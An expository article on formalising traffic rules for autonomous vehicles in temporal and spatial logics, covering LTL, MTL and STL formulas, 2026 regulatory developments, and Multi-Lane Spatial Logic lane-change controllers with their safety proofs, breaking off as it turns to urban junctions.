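# Formalising traffic rules in temporal and spatial logic for autonomous vehicles: abstract models and road networks

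## Traffic rules, formulas and the models in which they are true or false

Formalising traffic rules means translating road law into a language in which a computer can check whether a vehicle has obeyed it. Legislators write traffic codes for people, in ordinary language, and the codes differ between countries and sometimes between towns. Autonomous vehicles have to follow the same codes. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, called traffic rules fuzzy and poorly defined, and argued that engineers need a formal version to build compliance into a vehicle's planning software and to check it in simulation and testing.

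The tools for formalising traffic rules come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that developed around checking digital circuits and computer programs. Applying them to a traffic rule requires a formula that expresses the rule and an abstract model, which is a simplified mathematical description of traffic that keeps only the details needed to decide whether the formula is true. The formula is often short, and researchers disagree mostly about the model.

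### A red light in temporal logic

Take the rule that a car must not enter a junction on red. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic of order in time, it becomes

G(red → ¬enter)

Here *red* and *enter* are propositions, statements that are true or false at each instant. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and G means "always". At every instant, then, if the light is red, the car does not enter. LTL has three more operators in common use: F ("eventually"), X ("next") and U ("until"). Number the instants 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let φ and ψ stand for any two formulas. At instant *i*:

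- G φ is true if φ is true at *i* and at every later instant;
- F φ is true if φ is true at *i* or at some later instant;
- X φ is true if φ is true at *i* + 1;
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some instant *j*, no earlier than *i*, and φ is true at every instant from *i* up to but not including *j*.

Three cars at one junction show how the red-light formula works.

| Instant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
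|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | green | red | red | red | green |
| Car A | approaches | approaches | waits | waits | enters |
| Car B | approaches | approaches | enters | inside | leaves |
| Car C | enters | inside | leaves | away | away |

The formula is true of car A. It is false of car B, which enters at instant 2 under a red light, and nothing B does afterwards can make it true. Car C enters on green and is still crossing when the light changes. The formula is true of C because *enter* holds only at the moment of entry. If *enter* were replaced with a proposition *inside*, the formula would be false of C, although few drivers would say that C had broken the rule.

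The choice of temporal operator matters as much as the choice of proposition. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) illustrates LTL with a car that, facing a red light, must eventually stop before the intersection. If an engineer transcribes this with F alone, as G(red → F stopped), the formula is true even if car B runs the red light, drives round the block and stops at the same line ten minutes later. It is better to use "until", as in G(red → (¬enter U green)), which keeps the car out for as long as the light is red. But U also requires that the light eventually turns green, so if the lamp is stuck on red, the formula is false even of a car that waits forever. The "next" operator can allow for reaction time, as in G(red → X(red → ¬enter)), which forbids entry only from the second red instant onwards.

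LTL expresses only the order of events, so none of these formulas can distinguish five seconds from five hours. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to the operators. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example *sd* U[0,5] *stop*, which means that the car slows down until it comes to a complete stop, which it must do within five seconds. *TR2MTL* (2024), a framework that translates traffic rules into formulas with a large language model, uses MTL because many rules involve a duration.

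Signal temporal logic (STL) works on real-valued quantities that change over time, such as speed. The formula G[0,T](v(t) < v_max) is true if the speed v stays under the limit v_max throughout a scenario of length T. Its degree of satisfaction, called robustness, is the smallest value of v_max − v(t) during the scenario. With a limit of 50 km/h, a car that peaks at 47 has a robustness of +3, and a car that peaks at 56 has a robustness of −6. For the red light, robustness can be measured as the distance from a waiting car's front bumper to the stop line. Halting 0.4 metres short gives +0.4, and rolling 1.2 metres over the line gives −1.2. Manas and colleagues consider such a margin useful for laws that require a "sufficient" distance, because a true-or-false result doesn't show how close the case was.

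### What the words refer to

The values of *red* and *enter* in the table are stipulated. On a real road, they have to be computed before the formula can be true or false, and the model makes that computation possible. Logicians write M ⊨ φ, "M satisfies φ", when the formula φ is true in the model M. The same formula can be true in one model and false in another.

"Junction" and "enter" are defined using the road network, the part of the model that specifies which pieces of road exist and how they connect. The network is usually a directed graph in which each node is a piece of road and an arrow from one node to another means that a vehicle can drive from the first onto the second. An urban network has lane segments, which are stretches of lane between junctions, and crossing segments, which are pieces of a junction. A junction is a connected group of crossing segments, and *enter* is true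 at instant *i* if the car occupies a crossing segment at *i* and occupied none at *i* − 1. "Red" depends on the state of the lamp at that instant, but the network must also link each lamp to the lane segments it governs, because a car in the turning lane may face a green arrow while the lane beside it faces red.

Whether a car has entered a junction can depend on where the model's crossing segment begins. Suppose the stop line lies two metres before the edge of the junction, and a car halts on red with its front bumper one metre past the line. The car has entered if the crossing segment begins at the stop line, but not if it begins at the edge of the junction. The result also depends on how much space the model counts as the car. Some models let a car occupy its own length plus its current braking distance. At 50 km/h, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, that distance is about 12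 metres, so *enter* becomes true well before the car's body reaches the junction.

Esterle and colleagues formalised a set of German rules for dual carriageways. Their formulas all have the form G(premise → conclusion). According to Mehdipour and colleagues, Esterle's group applied these formulas to the paths of actual vehicles by turning each proposition into a predicate, a basic statement whose truth a program computes from the model. For example, "car *i* accelerates" became "car *i* accelerates at more than a_lim". Somebody has to choose a_lim, and a different value can change whether a driver breaks the rule, even though the formula stays the same.

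The red-light rule concerns one car and one lamp. Many other rules mention a gap, a lane or a line on the road. For example, a driver may pull out only into a sufficient gap and may not cross a solid line. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) identifies a spatial and a temporal aspect in every traffic rule. An LTL formula can include a spatial fact as a proposition, as in G(pull_out → gap), but LTL has no means of relating one spatial fact to another. Suppose three propositions mean that, on the same straight road, car A is ahead of car B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A. They cannot all be true at once, but LTL treats them as independent, so a program that searches for traffic satisfying a formula may return a situation in which all three are true.

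A recording of real traffic never contains the impossible queue, because its positions were measured. Researchers who examine only recordings can therefore compute *gap* from positions on a map and use a purely temporal logic. Reasoning about all possible traffic requires adding the geometry, either as extra axioms or within the logic itself. The work on a Digital Highway Code takes the second approach. It uses Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules (USL-TR) for the spatial part of a rule and a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks, for order and duration.

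### Four kinds of check

Given a formula and a model, a computer or a mathematician can work on several questions, whose answers are useful to different people.

A formula is satisfiable if some possible traffic fulfils it. Checking satisfiability is most useful for finding rules that conflict. For example, an invented ambulance rule, G(siren → F[0,10] enter), requires the car to enter the junction within ten seconds whenever an ambulance is waiting behind it. This rule and the red-light rule are satisfiable together, because traffic without ambulances can fulfil both. They become unsatisfiable when combined with a situation in which the siren sounds and the light stays red for the next thirty seconds, because the car cannot then obey both rules. This shows a designer that the car needs an order of priority among its rules, and a ministry could discover the same thing before publishing them.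 *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* proposes searching for such conflicts by running the automata for several rules in parallel.

Model checking is an automatic search through all behaviours of a model for one that breaks a formula. Suppose a controller reads the traffic light every half second. The light turns red just after a reading, when the car is one metre from the stop line, and the car crosses it. A model checker would return that sequence of events as a counterexample before anyone has built the car. The designer can then add an amber phase or a faster sensor to the model and run the search again. But if the model had omitted the half-second delay, the search would have found nothing wrong.

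A proof derives the formula from explicit assumptions and can cover infinitely many cases, for instance any number of cars on any road network of a certain shape. Proofs about traffic can be long, and people make mistakes in them, so some researchers use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Manas and colleagues cite the work of Rizaldi and colleagues, who formalised several traffic rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and verified the rule on safe distance. The guarantee holds under the given assumptions. An authority that receives such a proof can let the program check the steps and spend its time checking the assumptions, since any remaining error would have to be there.

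Monitoring checks a single behaviour, either afterwards from a recording or while the car is driving. Esterle and colleagues used recordings when they evaluated their dual-carriageway rules on a public dataset. A monitor needs data on the car's movements and surroundings but no access to its software, so it suits a tester on a track or a police force better than any of the other checks. Monitoring one journey gives no direct evidence about the next. A finite recording can show that a car violated an "always" formula at a particular instant, as car B did, but it cannot establish that the car will obey the formula for ever. Researchers call formulas of this "never at any time" type safety specifications, though the name can mislead. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification in this sense, although changing lanes is often acceptable.

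Planning software can also search for a path that satisfies the formulas. An error in a formula is then more serious, because the car will follow the faulty formula when it drives.

### Legal duties in late 2026

Courts usually deal with a human driver's traffic violation after it happens. Legislators are making compliance with traffic law a condition of approval for automated vehicles, so manufacturers must provide evidence of compliance before a vehicle carries people.

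In Great Britain, under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Under section 44, a vehicle commits an infraction if, with its automation engaged, it does anything that would be an offence if a person were in control, or that would make someone liable to a penalty charge under road traffic law. Anyone applying this test must assume that nothing can be proved about the hypothetical person's mental state.

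This definition suits formal checking rather well, because whether the car ran the light depends on positions and lamps, which a model can include, and not on anyone's intentions. "Acceptably low risk" fits less well, because a single lapse in a million junctions makes G(red → ¬enter) false, while the Act tolerates some lapses. A monitor could check each case and count the failures, but officials would still have to decide how many are acceptable.

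Section 44 was not yet in force on 20 July 2026, but the government has published draft safety principles in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the first principle, vehicles must obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks. The general standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. Officials considered a numerical target but left it out, in part because British trials are too small to yield statistically significant results. The draft instead describes behaviours that assessors can test before authorisation. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, gave 9 September as the closing date for responses and expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

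The wording in the European Union is stricter and makes no allowance for risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, the driving system "shall comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". The manufacturer must document how it verified that the system respects traffic rules, and an approval authority or its technical service assesses the performance requirements. The regulation applies directly in Germany, where the national Road Traffic Act has also contained provisions on vehicles with autonomous driving functions since 2021. A car that crosses from Germany into France needs a different set of formulas, and quite possibly different predicates.

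In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted rules for automated driving systems under two international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* listed the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain among the supporters. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July of draft Regulation No. 185, which counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before late January 2027.

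The regulation's general approach determines how much room it leaves for formal evidence. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A model-checking result or a proof could be part of that evidence if the assessor accepts the model.

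Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who observes an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle may issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the procedure on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must pass the notice on to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to report may lose its permit. After a notice, the department investigates, decides on any remedy, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). The officer's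 notice is in effect a human monitor's verdict on one run. A formal monitor working from the vehicle's own recording could confirm or contest it if both sides accepted the same formula and the same model.

The DMV went further and barred the driverless cars of the robotaxi company Waymo from California's freeways with effect from 11 November 2026. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cars that kept driving into construction zones despite corrective measures. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and no collision took place near the construction site. The company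 then paused its freeway driving across the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The rule to stay out of a closed stretch of road is as simple as the rule to stop at a red light, and its formula, G ¬in_closure, is shorter. But if the model's road network still shows the lane as open after road workers have closed it, *in_closure* is false at every instant and the formula is true of all three cars. A checker using that outdated network would have reported no violation, whatever went wrong inside the vehicles.

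### What should the model contain?

Researchers have used three main kinds of model to determine whether a formalised traffic rule is true or false. The first is based on reserved space. Multi-Lane Spatial Logic and its urban extensions, including *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), describe each car by the pieces of lane and junction that it occupies now or signals an intention to occupy next. The second is the measured trajectory, a record of positions and speeds on a detailed map, from which a program computes the predicates that MTL or STL formulas need. The third drops most of the measurements and keeps a grid of cells, or relations such as "ahead of" and "to the left of", so that a program has far fewer situations to distinguish.

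## The case for reasoning about reserved space: motorways

Two cars collide when they occupy the same piece of road at the same moment. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) bases its model of motorway traffic on this observation. Each car reserves a stretch of road long enough to stop in. Cars cannot collide as long as their reservations never overlap, and the proof that reservations never overlap can omit the equations of motion.

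Engineers more often treat traffic as a dynamical system, in which differential equations determine each car's position and speed over time. According to Linker's *Proofs for Traffic Safety* (2015), this makes a safety proof far more complex, because it must derive the space around every car from those equations. Earlier work ran into this difficulty. In the Californian PATH project on automated highways, Lygeros and colleagues sketched a proof that included the car dynamics, but it permitted collisions at low speed and left out the case of two cars moving into the same lane. Damm and colleagues had a proof rule for two vehicles, but nobody knew how to extend it to a whole motorway.

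The reserved-space approach still uses the equations for a car's dynamics to determine how long a reservation has to be, since a fast car needs more room to stop than a slow one. The proof takes that length as given and deals only with where reservations lie relative to each other. Linker describes a lower layer, which contains the dynamics and supplies the size of the occupied space, and an upper layer, which contains the spatial reasoning and triggers changes of manoeuvre. Once someone has proved a lane-change protocol safe on the upper layer, an engineer only has to show that a particular car's dynamics satisfy the protocol's constraints.

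### The traffic snapshot

The motorway in the model has lanes numbered 0 to N, all running in the same direction. Positions along it are real numbers, and the road has no beginning or end. A traffic snapshot is the state of all traffic at one instant, written TS = (res, clm, pos, spd, acc). For each car C,

- res(C) is the set of lanes that C reserves;
- clm(C) is the set of lanes that C claims;
- pos(C) is the position of C's rear;
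- spd(C) and acc(C) are its speed and acceleration.

A reservation is the space a car counts as occupying now. A claim is the space it announces it wants to occupy next, and setting a claim corresponds to switching on the turn signal. Both begin at the car's rear and extend forwards over its safety envelope, which is the car's length plus its current braking distance. Suppose car E is 5 metres long, drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is 25 metres, so its envelope is 30 metres. If its rear is at position 100 on lane 1, E reserves that lane from 100 to 130.

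The snapshot contains no steering angle and no sideways position. A car that is changing lanes simply reserves both lanes until it has finished. Six kinds of transition lead from one snapshot to another:

| Transition | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| t seconds pass | none | every position becomes pos + spd·t + ½·acc·t², every speed becomes spd + acc·t |
| acc(C, a) | none | C's acceleration becomes a |
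| c(C, n) | C reserves one lane, claims none, and n is next to its lane | C claims lane n |
| wd c(C) | none | C gives up its claim |
| r(C) | none | C's claim becomes a reservation, in addition to the one it has |
| wd r(C, n) | C reserves two lanes, one of which is n | C keeps only lane n |

A complete lane change by E from lane 1 to lane 2 is the sequence c(E, 2), some seconds of driving, r(E), more driving while E moves across, and wd r(E, 2). *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (Linker and Hilscher, 2013) added explicit conditions that rule out absurd snapshots. Under these conditions, every car reserves one lane or two neighbouring ones and claims at most one lane, which must be next to the lane it reserves. A car that is already changing lanes claims none. All six transitions preserve these conditions.

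### Views and sensors

A snapshot can contain infinitely many cars, most of them irrelevant to any one driver. In Linker's example, two cars are 100 kilometres apart, and the behaviour of one should not affect the safety of the other. A formula therefore applies to a view, the bounded part of the snapshot around the car whose perspective it takes, called the ego car. A view is a triple V = (L, X, E), where L is an interval of lanes, X is an interval of positions and E is the ego car. E's standard view contains all lanes from pos(E) − h to pos(E) + h, where the horizon h is at least the distance that a car with the weakest brakes needs to stop from top speed.

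E's sensors determine what it perceives within its view. The sensor function Ω_E(C, TS) returns the length of car C as E perceives it, so E takes C to occupy the road from pos(C) to pos(C) + Ω_E(C, TS), cut off at the edges of the view. Hilscher and colleagues considered two versions of this function. Under perfect knowledge, it returns the length of the whole safety envelope for every car. In the more realistic version, it returns the envelope's length only for E itself and the physical length for all other cars.

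Linker works through an example with perfect knowledge. Car E's view covers lanes 1 and 2 from position 12 to 42. Car B reserves lane 1 from 3.5 to 15, and E perceives only the part from 12 to 15. Car C, on lane 3, is outside the view. E reserves lane 2 from 14 to 27 and claims the same stretch of lane 1. The claim overlaps B's reservation between 14 and 15, so E would have to stay in its lane.

### The logic

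Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL) is a logic of free, reserved and claimed space. Its model is interval temporal logic, which describes a period of time by cutting it into consecutive parts. MLSL cuts up road instead. Its formulas have the syntax

φ ::= true | u = v | free | re(γ) | cl(γ) | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ¬φ₁ | ∃v: φ₁ | φ₁ ⌢ φ₂ | φ₂ / φ₁

Here u and v are variables for cars, γ is a variable or the name of a car, and the special variable *ego* always refers to the ego car. The symbols ∧ and ∃ mean "and" and "there is". The last two forms are the chops. Hilscher and colleagues write the second chop by stacking one formula on top of the other, for which the slash is a substitute that fits on one line. For a view with lanes L and positions X = [r, t]:

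- free is true if L is a single lane, X has a length greater than zero, and no car's reservation or claim on that lane reaches into the interior of X;
- re(γ) is true if L is a single lane, X has a length greater than zero, and γ's reservation fills the whole of it;
- cl(γ) is true under the same conditions for γ's claim;
- φ₁ ⌢ φ₂ is true if some position s between r and t divides the view so that φ₁ is true of the part from r to s and φ₂ of the part from s to t;
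- φ₂ / φ₁ is true if the view can be divided between two lanes so that φ₁ is true of the lower lanes and φ₂ of the upper ones. Either part may be empty.

The quantifier ∃ ranges over the cars in the view. *Enforcing Timing Properties in Motorway Traffic* (2023), which still uses the 2011 model, explicitly limits the range of car variables to a finite set.

If E is on lane 1 from 100 to 130, re(E) is true of that stretch and of the shorter stretch from 110 to 120, because E covers both. It is false of the stretch from 90 to 130, because E does not cover the first ten metres. The 2011 definition mistakenly compared the full set of lanes a car reserves with the single lane in the view, so for a car reserving lanes 1 and 2 the formula was true of neither lane. Hilscher, Linker and Olderog corrected this in *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads* by first restricting the set to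 the lanes in the view, and noted that the earlier results remain valid.

Suppose a car H reserves lane 1 from 150 to 190. The formula re(E) ⌢ free ⌢ re(H) then holds for lane 1 between 100 and 190, with cuts at 130 and 150. It contains no numbers, so it would also hold if the gap were one metre or half a kilometre. But it does fix the order of the cars, because a stretch can be free in front of E and behind H only if pos(E) is smaller than pos(H). The impossible queue of three cars, which LTL needs extra axioms to exclude, therefore occurs in no snapshot.

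The chop between lanes describes cars side by side, or one car on two lanes. While E signals to the left, cl(E) / re(E) is true of lanes 1 and 2 between 100 and 130. If a car's name or variable stands alone as a formula, it abbreviates "reserved or claimed by this car", so ⟨ego / ego⟩ is true whenever the ego car is claiming a lane or changing lanes. The angle brackets mean "somewhere" and combine both chops:

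⟨φ⟩ ≡ true ⌢ (true / φ / true) ⌢ true

The two outer chops cut away the road behind and ahead, and the inner ones cut away the lanes above and below. What remains is a rectangle anywhere in the view of which φ is true. With this operator, a collision from the point of view of the ego car becomes

∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

The formula is true if some stretch of some lane belongs to both cars' reservations. Reservations that only touch at a point do not count as overlapping, because re requires a length greater than zero.

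### One claim and three other cars

Before E can move to lane 2, it has to know whether the space it wants is available. Hilscher and colleagues call the relevant formula the potential-collision check:

pc(c) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ c⟩

The formula holds for a car c if c's reservation or claim overlaps E's claim. Suppose E claims lane 2 from 100 to 130 metres, and consider three possible cars on that lane, each 5 metres long.

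| Car on lane 2 | Its reservation | Overlap with E's claim | Its space if E perceives only lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, ahead | 140 to 180 | none | 140 to 145, no overlap |
| G, ahead | 125 to 165 | 125 to 130 | 125 to 130, overlap found |
| D, behind | 60 to 105 | 100 to 105 | 60 to 65, overlap missed |

Car F is not an obstacle. E's claim overlaps car G in the five metres from 125 to 130, so pc(G) is true and triggers the check. For both cars, it makes no difference whether E perceives the envelope or only the length, because an envelope extends forwards from the car's rear. E's claim reaches G from behind, so only the position of G's rear matters.

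The difference is dangerous in D's case. D has an envelope of 45 metres, which corresponds to about 91 km/h at the same braking strength. If E moved over and stopped abruptly at 100, D could not stop before reaching it. Under perfect knowledge, pc(D) is true and E stays where it is. If E perceives only lengths, pc(D) is false, because E finds 35 metres of free road between D's front bumper and E's own claim.

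### The lane-change controller

Hilscher and colleagues designed a controller called LCP for cars with perfect knowledge. It is a timed automaton with four states, and its conditions are MLSL formulas. The variable n holds the car's current lane, l holds the target lane and x is a clock.

- In q₀ the car drives on one lane and its reservation overlaps no other. If there is a lane to the left or right, the car may claim it, which leads to q₁.
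- In q₁ the controller evaluates the potential-collision check. If pc(c) is true of any car c, the car withdraws its claim and returns to q₀. Otherwise the controller sets x to zero and moves to q₂.
- In q₂ the car still holds only a claim. It may remain here for at most a time t_o, and only while there is no potential collision. If another car's reservation or claim comes to overlap its own claim, it withdraws and returns to q₀. If the space stays clear, it can turn its claim into a reservation, reset the clock and go to q₃.
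- In q₃ the car has reserved both lanes and moves across, which takes at most a time t_lc. It then gives up the old lane, sets n to l and is back in q₀.

E passes through all four states if F is the only car on lane 2, but gets no further than q₁ if G is there. Two cars on lanes 1 and 3 may claim the same stretch of lane 2 at once without harm, because a claim is only an announcement. However, neither can reserve that stretch while the other's claim remains.

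A simpler controller could skip the claim, test whether the target space overlaps any reservation and reserve it at once. Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers*, showed that this is sufficient as long as only one transition happens at a time, which the 2011 safety proof assumes. If two cars can act simultaneously, it fails because both could find the same gap empty and reserve it. Bochmann and colleagues recognised this as the mutual-exclusion problem, which arises when several programs share a resource that only one may use at a time. One of the earliest solutions, Dekker's algorithm, has each program announce its claim and use the resource only if the other has not claimed it. LCP follows the same principle and remains safe when transitions coincide, provided that a car holds its claim long enough for all surrounding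 cars to register it.

Simultaneous events can also cause trouble when a fast car on the target lane closes the last bit of distance just as E makes its reservation. Bochmann and colleagues proposed enlarging the space that E checks by a small margin at both ends. The size of this margin depends on how much the cars' speeds can differ and how long a car takes to read the others' reservations.

None of this ensures that a car ever gets to change lanes. In *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, Schwammberger (2018) checked the controller in the model checker UPPAAL with three cars driving at the same constant speed. Cars A and B drove almost level on lanes 2 and 0, and both wanted lane 1. UPPAAL found no collision, but it found a run in which A and B repeatedly claimed lane 1 and withdrew without any time passing. The third car never changed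 lanes in that run either, although it had free lanes beside it. Schwammberger fixed this by requiring a minimum stay in q₁. A and B could still block each other indefinitely, so she added a state in which a car waits between one and four time units after a failed attempt. The cars can wait for different lengths of time, which breaks the symmetry between them. With both changes, every car eventually changed lanes in every run, although one car might still succeed far more often than another.

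### The safety theorem

Safety for the whole motorway is the formula

Safe ≡ ∀c, d: c ≠ d ⇒ ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

which means that any two different cars have disjoint reservations. The theorem depends on three assumptions.

- A1: there is an initial snapshot that is safe.
- A2: every car has a distance controller that keeps a safe snapshot safe while time passes and when a car changes its acceleration.
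- A3: every car has the lane-change controller LCP.

Given these assumptions, every snapshot that traffic can reach from the initial one is safe, however many cars there are.

All of the physics is in A2. Suppose E's envelope ends at 130 and the car ahead on the same lane has its rear at 140. If E drives five metres per second faster than that car and neither changes speed, the gap between envelope and car closes in two seconds. A2 requires E to slow down before then, which also shortens its envelope. During a lane change, E must keep this distance on both lanes, and a car behind it on the new lane must start treating E as the car ahead. Hilscher and colleagues did not construct a distance controller that does this, and their proof does not cover whether a real vehicle could meet the requirement.

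The proof is by induction on the number of transitions since the initial snapshot. The initial snapshot is safe by A1. Suppose traffic is safe after k transitions. The next transition can be one of six kinds. The passing of time and a change of acceleration preserve safety by A2. Making or withdrawing a claim does not change any reservation. Giving up one of two reservations only frees space. Only r(E), by which a car E turns its claim into a reservation, could create an overlap.

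LCP permits r(E) only from state q₂, in which no reservation or claim of another car overlaps E's claim. In particular,

¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

Because traffic was safe until now, it is also true that

¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

"Somewhere" distributes over "or": a view contains a stretch that is φ₁ or φ₂ exactly if it contains a stretch that is φ₁ or a stretch that is φ₂. The two formulas therefore combine into one:

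¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨(cl(ego) ∨ re(ego)) ∧ re(c)⟩

This formula describes the snapshot before the transition, and the theorem needs a formula about the snapshot after it. The Reservation Lemma makes the connection. Take any formula about the later snapshot that does not mention E's claim, and replace re(E) with re(E) ∨ cl(E) throughout. The new formula is true before r(E) exactly if the original is true afterwards. The reason is that r(E) moves nothing. It leaves positions and speeds alone, so E's envelope keeps its length, and the space E has reserved afterwards is precisely the space it had reserved or claimed before. Applied to the combined formula, the lemma gives

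¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

for the new snapshot, which is what safety means from E's point of view. E was an arbitrary car, so the argument covers reservations by all the others too.

In the example with car F, E has reserved lane 1 from 100 to 130 and claimed the same stretch of lane 2. After r(E), it has reserved both stretches. The induction hypothesis ensures that no other car had reserved any part of the stretch in lane 1, and the condition in q₂ ensures the same for lane 2. The step never involves more than two cars at a time, so the number of cars on the motorway does not matter.

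Hilscher and colleagues proved the Reservation Lemma informally. Linker and Hilscher later derived a variant of it in a formal proof system and interpreted it to mean that no car changes lanes without first setting its turn signal.

### When cars perceive only lengths

The theorem fails for cars that know their own envelope but can sense only the physical length of others. For example, E finds no potential collision with D and reserves lane 2 from 100 to 130, but D's reservation extends to 105, so the two overlap. In *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL*, Linker used a proof assistant to confirm that the original conditions on lane changes do not guarantee safety with such sensors.

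D itself knows how far its envelope reaches. Hilscher and colleagues therefore replaced LCP with two controllers that run side by side in every car: LC for changing lanes and HC for helping another car to do so. E first claims the lane and checks for potential collisions as before, which deals with cars ahead such as G. It then broadcasts a request. A potential helper is a car c on the target lane with nothing but free road between it and the claim:

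ph(c) ≡ ⟨re(c) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(ego)⟩

From E's perspective, D satisfies this condition, with 35 metres of free road in between. When D's controller HC receives the request, it checks the same pattern from D's side, ⟨re(ego) ⌢ free ⌢ cl(E)⟩, where ego is now D. D's reservation, at its true length, extends past the start of E's claim. There is no free road between them, so the formula is false and HC sends no reply. When the waiting time t_o runs out with D still there, E withdraws its claim.

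Now suppose D's rear is at 50 instead of 60. Its envelope ends at 95, which leaves five free metres, so the formula is true. HC accepts E's request, allowing E to reserve the lane, unless D is changing lanes itself when the request arrives. After accepting, HC rejects every other car's request to enter the gap in front of D until E has finished or the time t_lc has passed. Otherwise, a car from lane 3 could move in between D and E. D never needs information about E's envelope, because that extends forwards, away from D.

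Cars further back on lane 2 do not need to take part. Their reservations are disjoint from D's by the induction hypothesis, so their envelopes end before D's rear.

Sometimes no car answers because none is behind E. E may then reserve the lane after t_o if its view shows no potential helper and no potential collision. This is safe only if the envelope of a car outside E's view cannot reach E's claim. The fourth assumption, A4, guarantees this by requiring the horizon to be at least as long as the longest safety envelope of any car. If the longest envelope is 150 metres, E must see at least 150 metres back, and the envelope of a car beyond that distance ends before E's rear.

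The same induction works if we assume A4 and replace LCP in A3 with LC and HC. The reservation step now has two cases. If a helper has answered yes, HC's check ensures that the helper's reservation and E's claim are disjoint, and the Reservation Lemma carries this over to the new snapshot. If there was no helper, A4 rules out an overlap from behind.

Bochmann and colleagues used a standard method for deriving communication protocols to find a simpler arrangement, in which the helper reports its safety distance but makes no decision. D would report 45 metres, and E would add this to D's position, get 105 and withdraw.

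### Oncoming traffic on country roads

A country road, unlike a motorway, has oncoming traffic, and E may have to overtake in the oncoming lane. In the country-road paper of 2013, Hilscher and colleagues kept the snapshot and its transitions but divided the cars into two groups by direction of travel. They also made the sensor function signed. An oncoming car with its rear at 500 and an envelope of 50 has a sensor value of −50, so it occupies the road from 450 to 500, which is ahead of its rear in its direction of travel.

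The logic also needed lengths. The first version of MLSL had included a way of measuring them, and its authors noticed to their surprise that neither the motorway controllers nor the proofs made use of it. An overtaking driver cannot do without it, because it isn't enough that some of the oncoming lane is free. MLSL for country roads therefore has an additional basic formula ℓ = θ, which is true if the view has length θ. (With length measurement the logic is undecidable, as Linker and Hilscher proved.)

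Overtaking has three phases: moving out, passing and moving back. Before E turns its claim on the oncoming lane into a reservation, its controller checks that no other car has reserved or claimed the same space and that there is room in front of the slower car for E to return. It also checks that the oncoming lane is free for the distance E needs for all three phases, plus the greatest distance an oncoming car could cover meanwhile. If moving out takes 100 metres, passing 300 and moving back 100, and an oncoming car could cover 500 metres in that time, E needs 1,000 metres of free road ahead of its claim.

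E then broadcasts a message that it is overtaking. The slower car must hold its speed and refuse any car that wants to enter the space in front of it, and E refuses cars that want to move into its path on the oncoming lane. Distance controllers now only have to keep apart cars travelling in the same direction, so the overtaking protocol alone must prevent overlaps between opposing cars. Hilscher and colleagues only sketched the proof of this. In its worst case, the oncoming car's envelope has reached E's reservation, without overlapping it, when E gives up the lane.

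All this requires E to see much further than on a motorway. The horizon must cover the longest safety envelope plus twice the greatest distance a car can travel while overtaking. Hilscher and colleagues estimated that a car at 100 km/h needs about 17 seconds and 500 metres to pass one at 80 km/h, and they put the necessary horizon at 1.5 kilometres. They assumed perfect knowledge throughout, so E would have to perceive the safety envelope of every car within that distance.

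## Extending reserved space to junctions: the urban road network

The safety proofs for motorways and country roads rely on lanes that run side by side and never end. Every car has a position on one common scale, so it is always clear which of two cars is further along, but this is not always clear at a junction.

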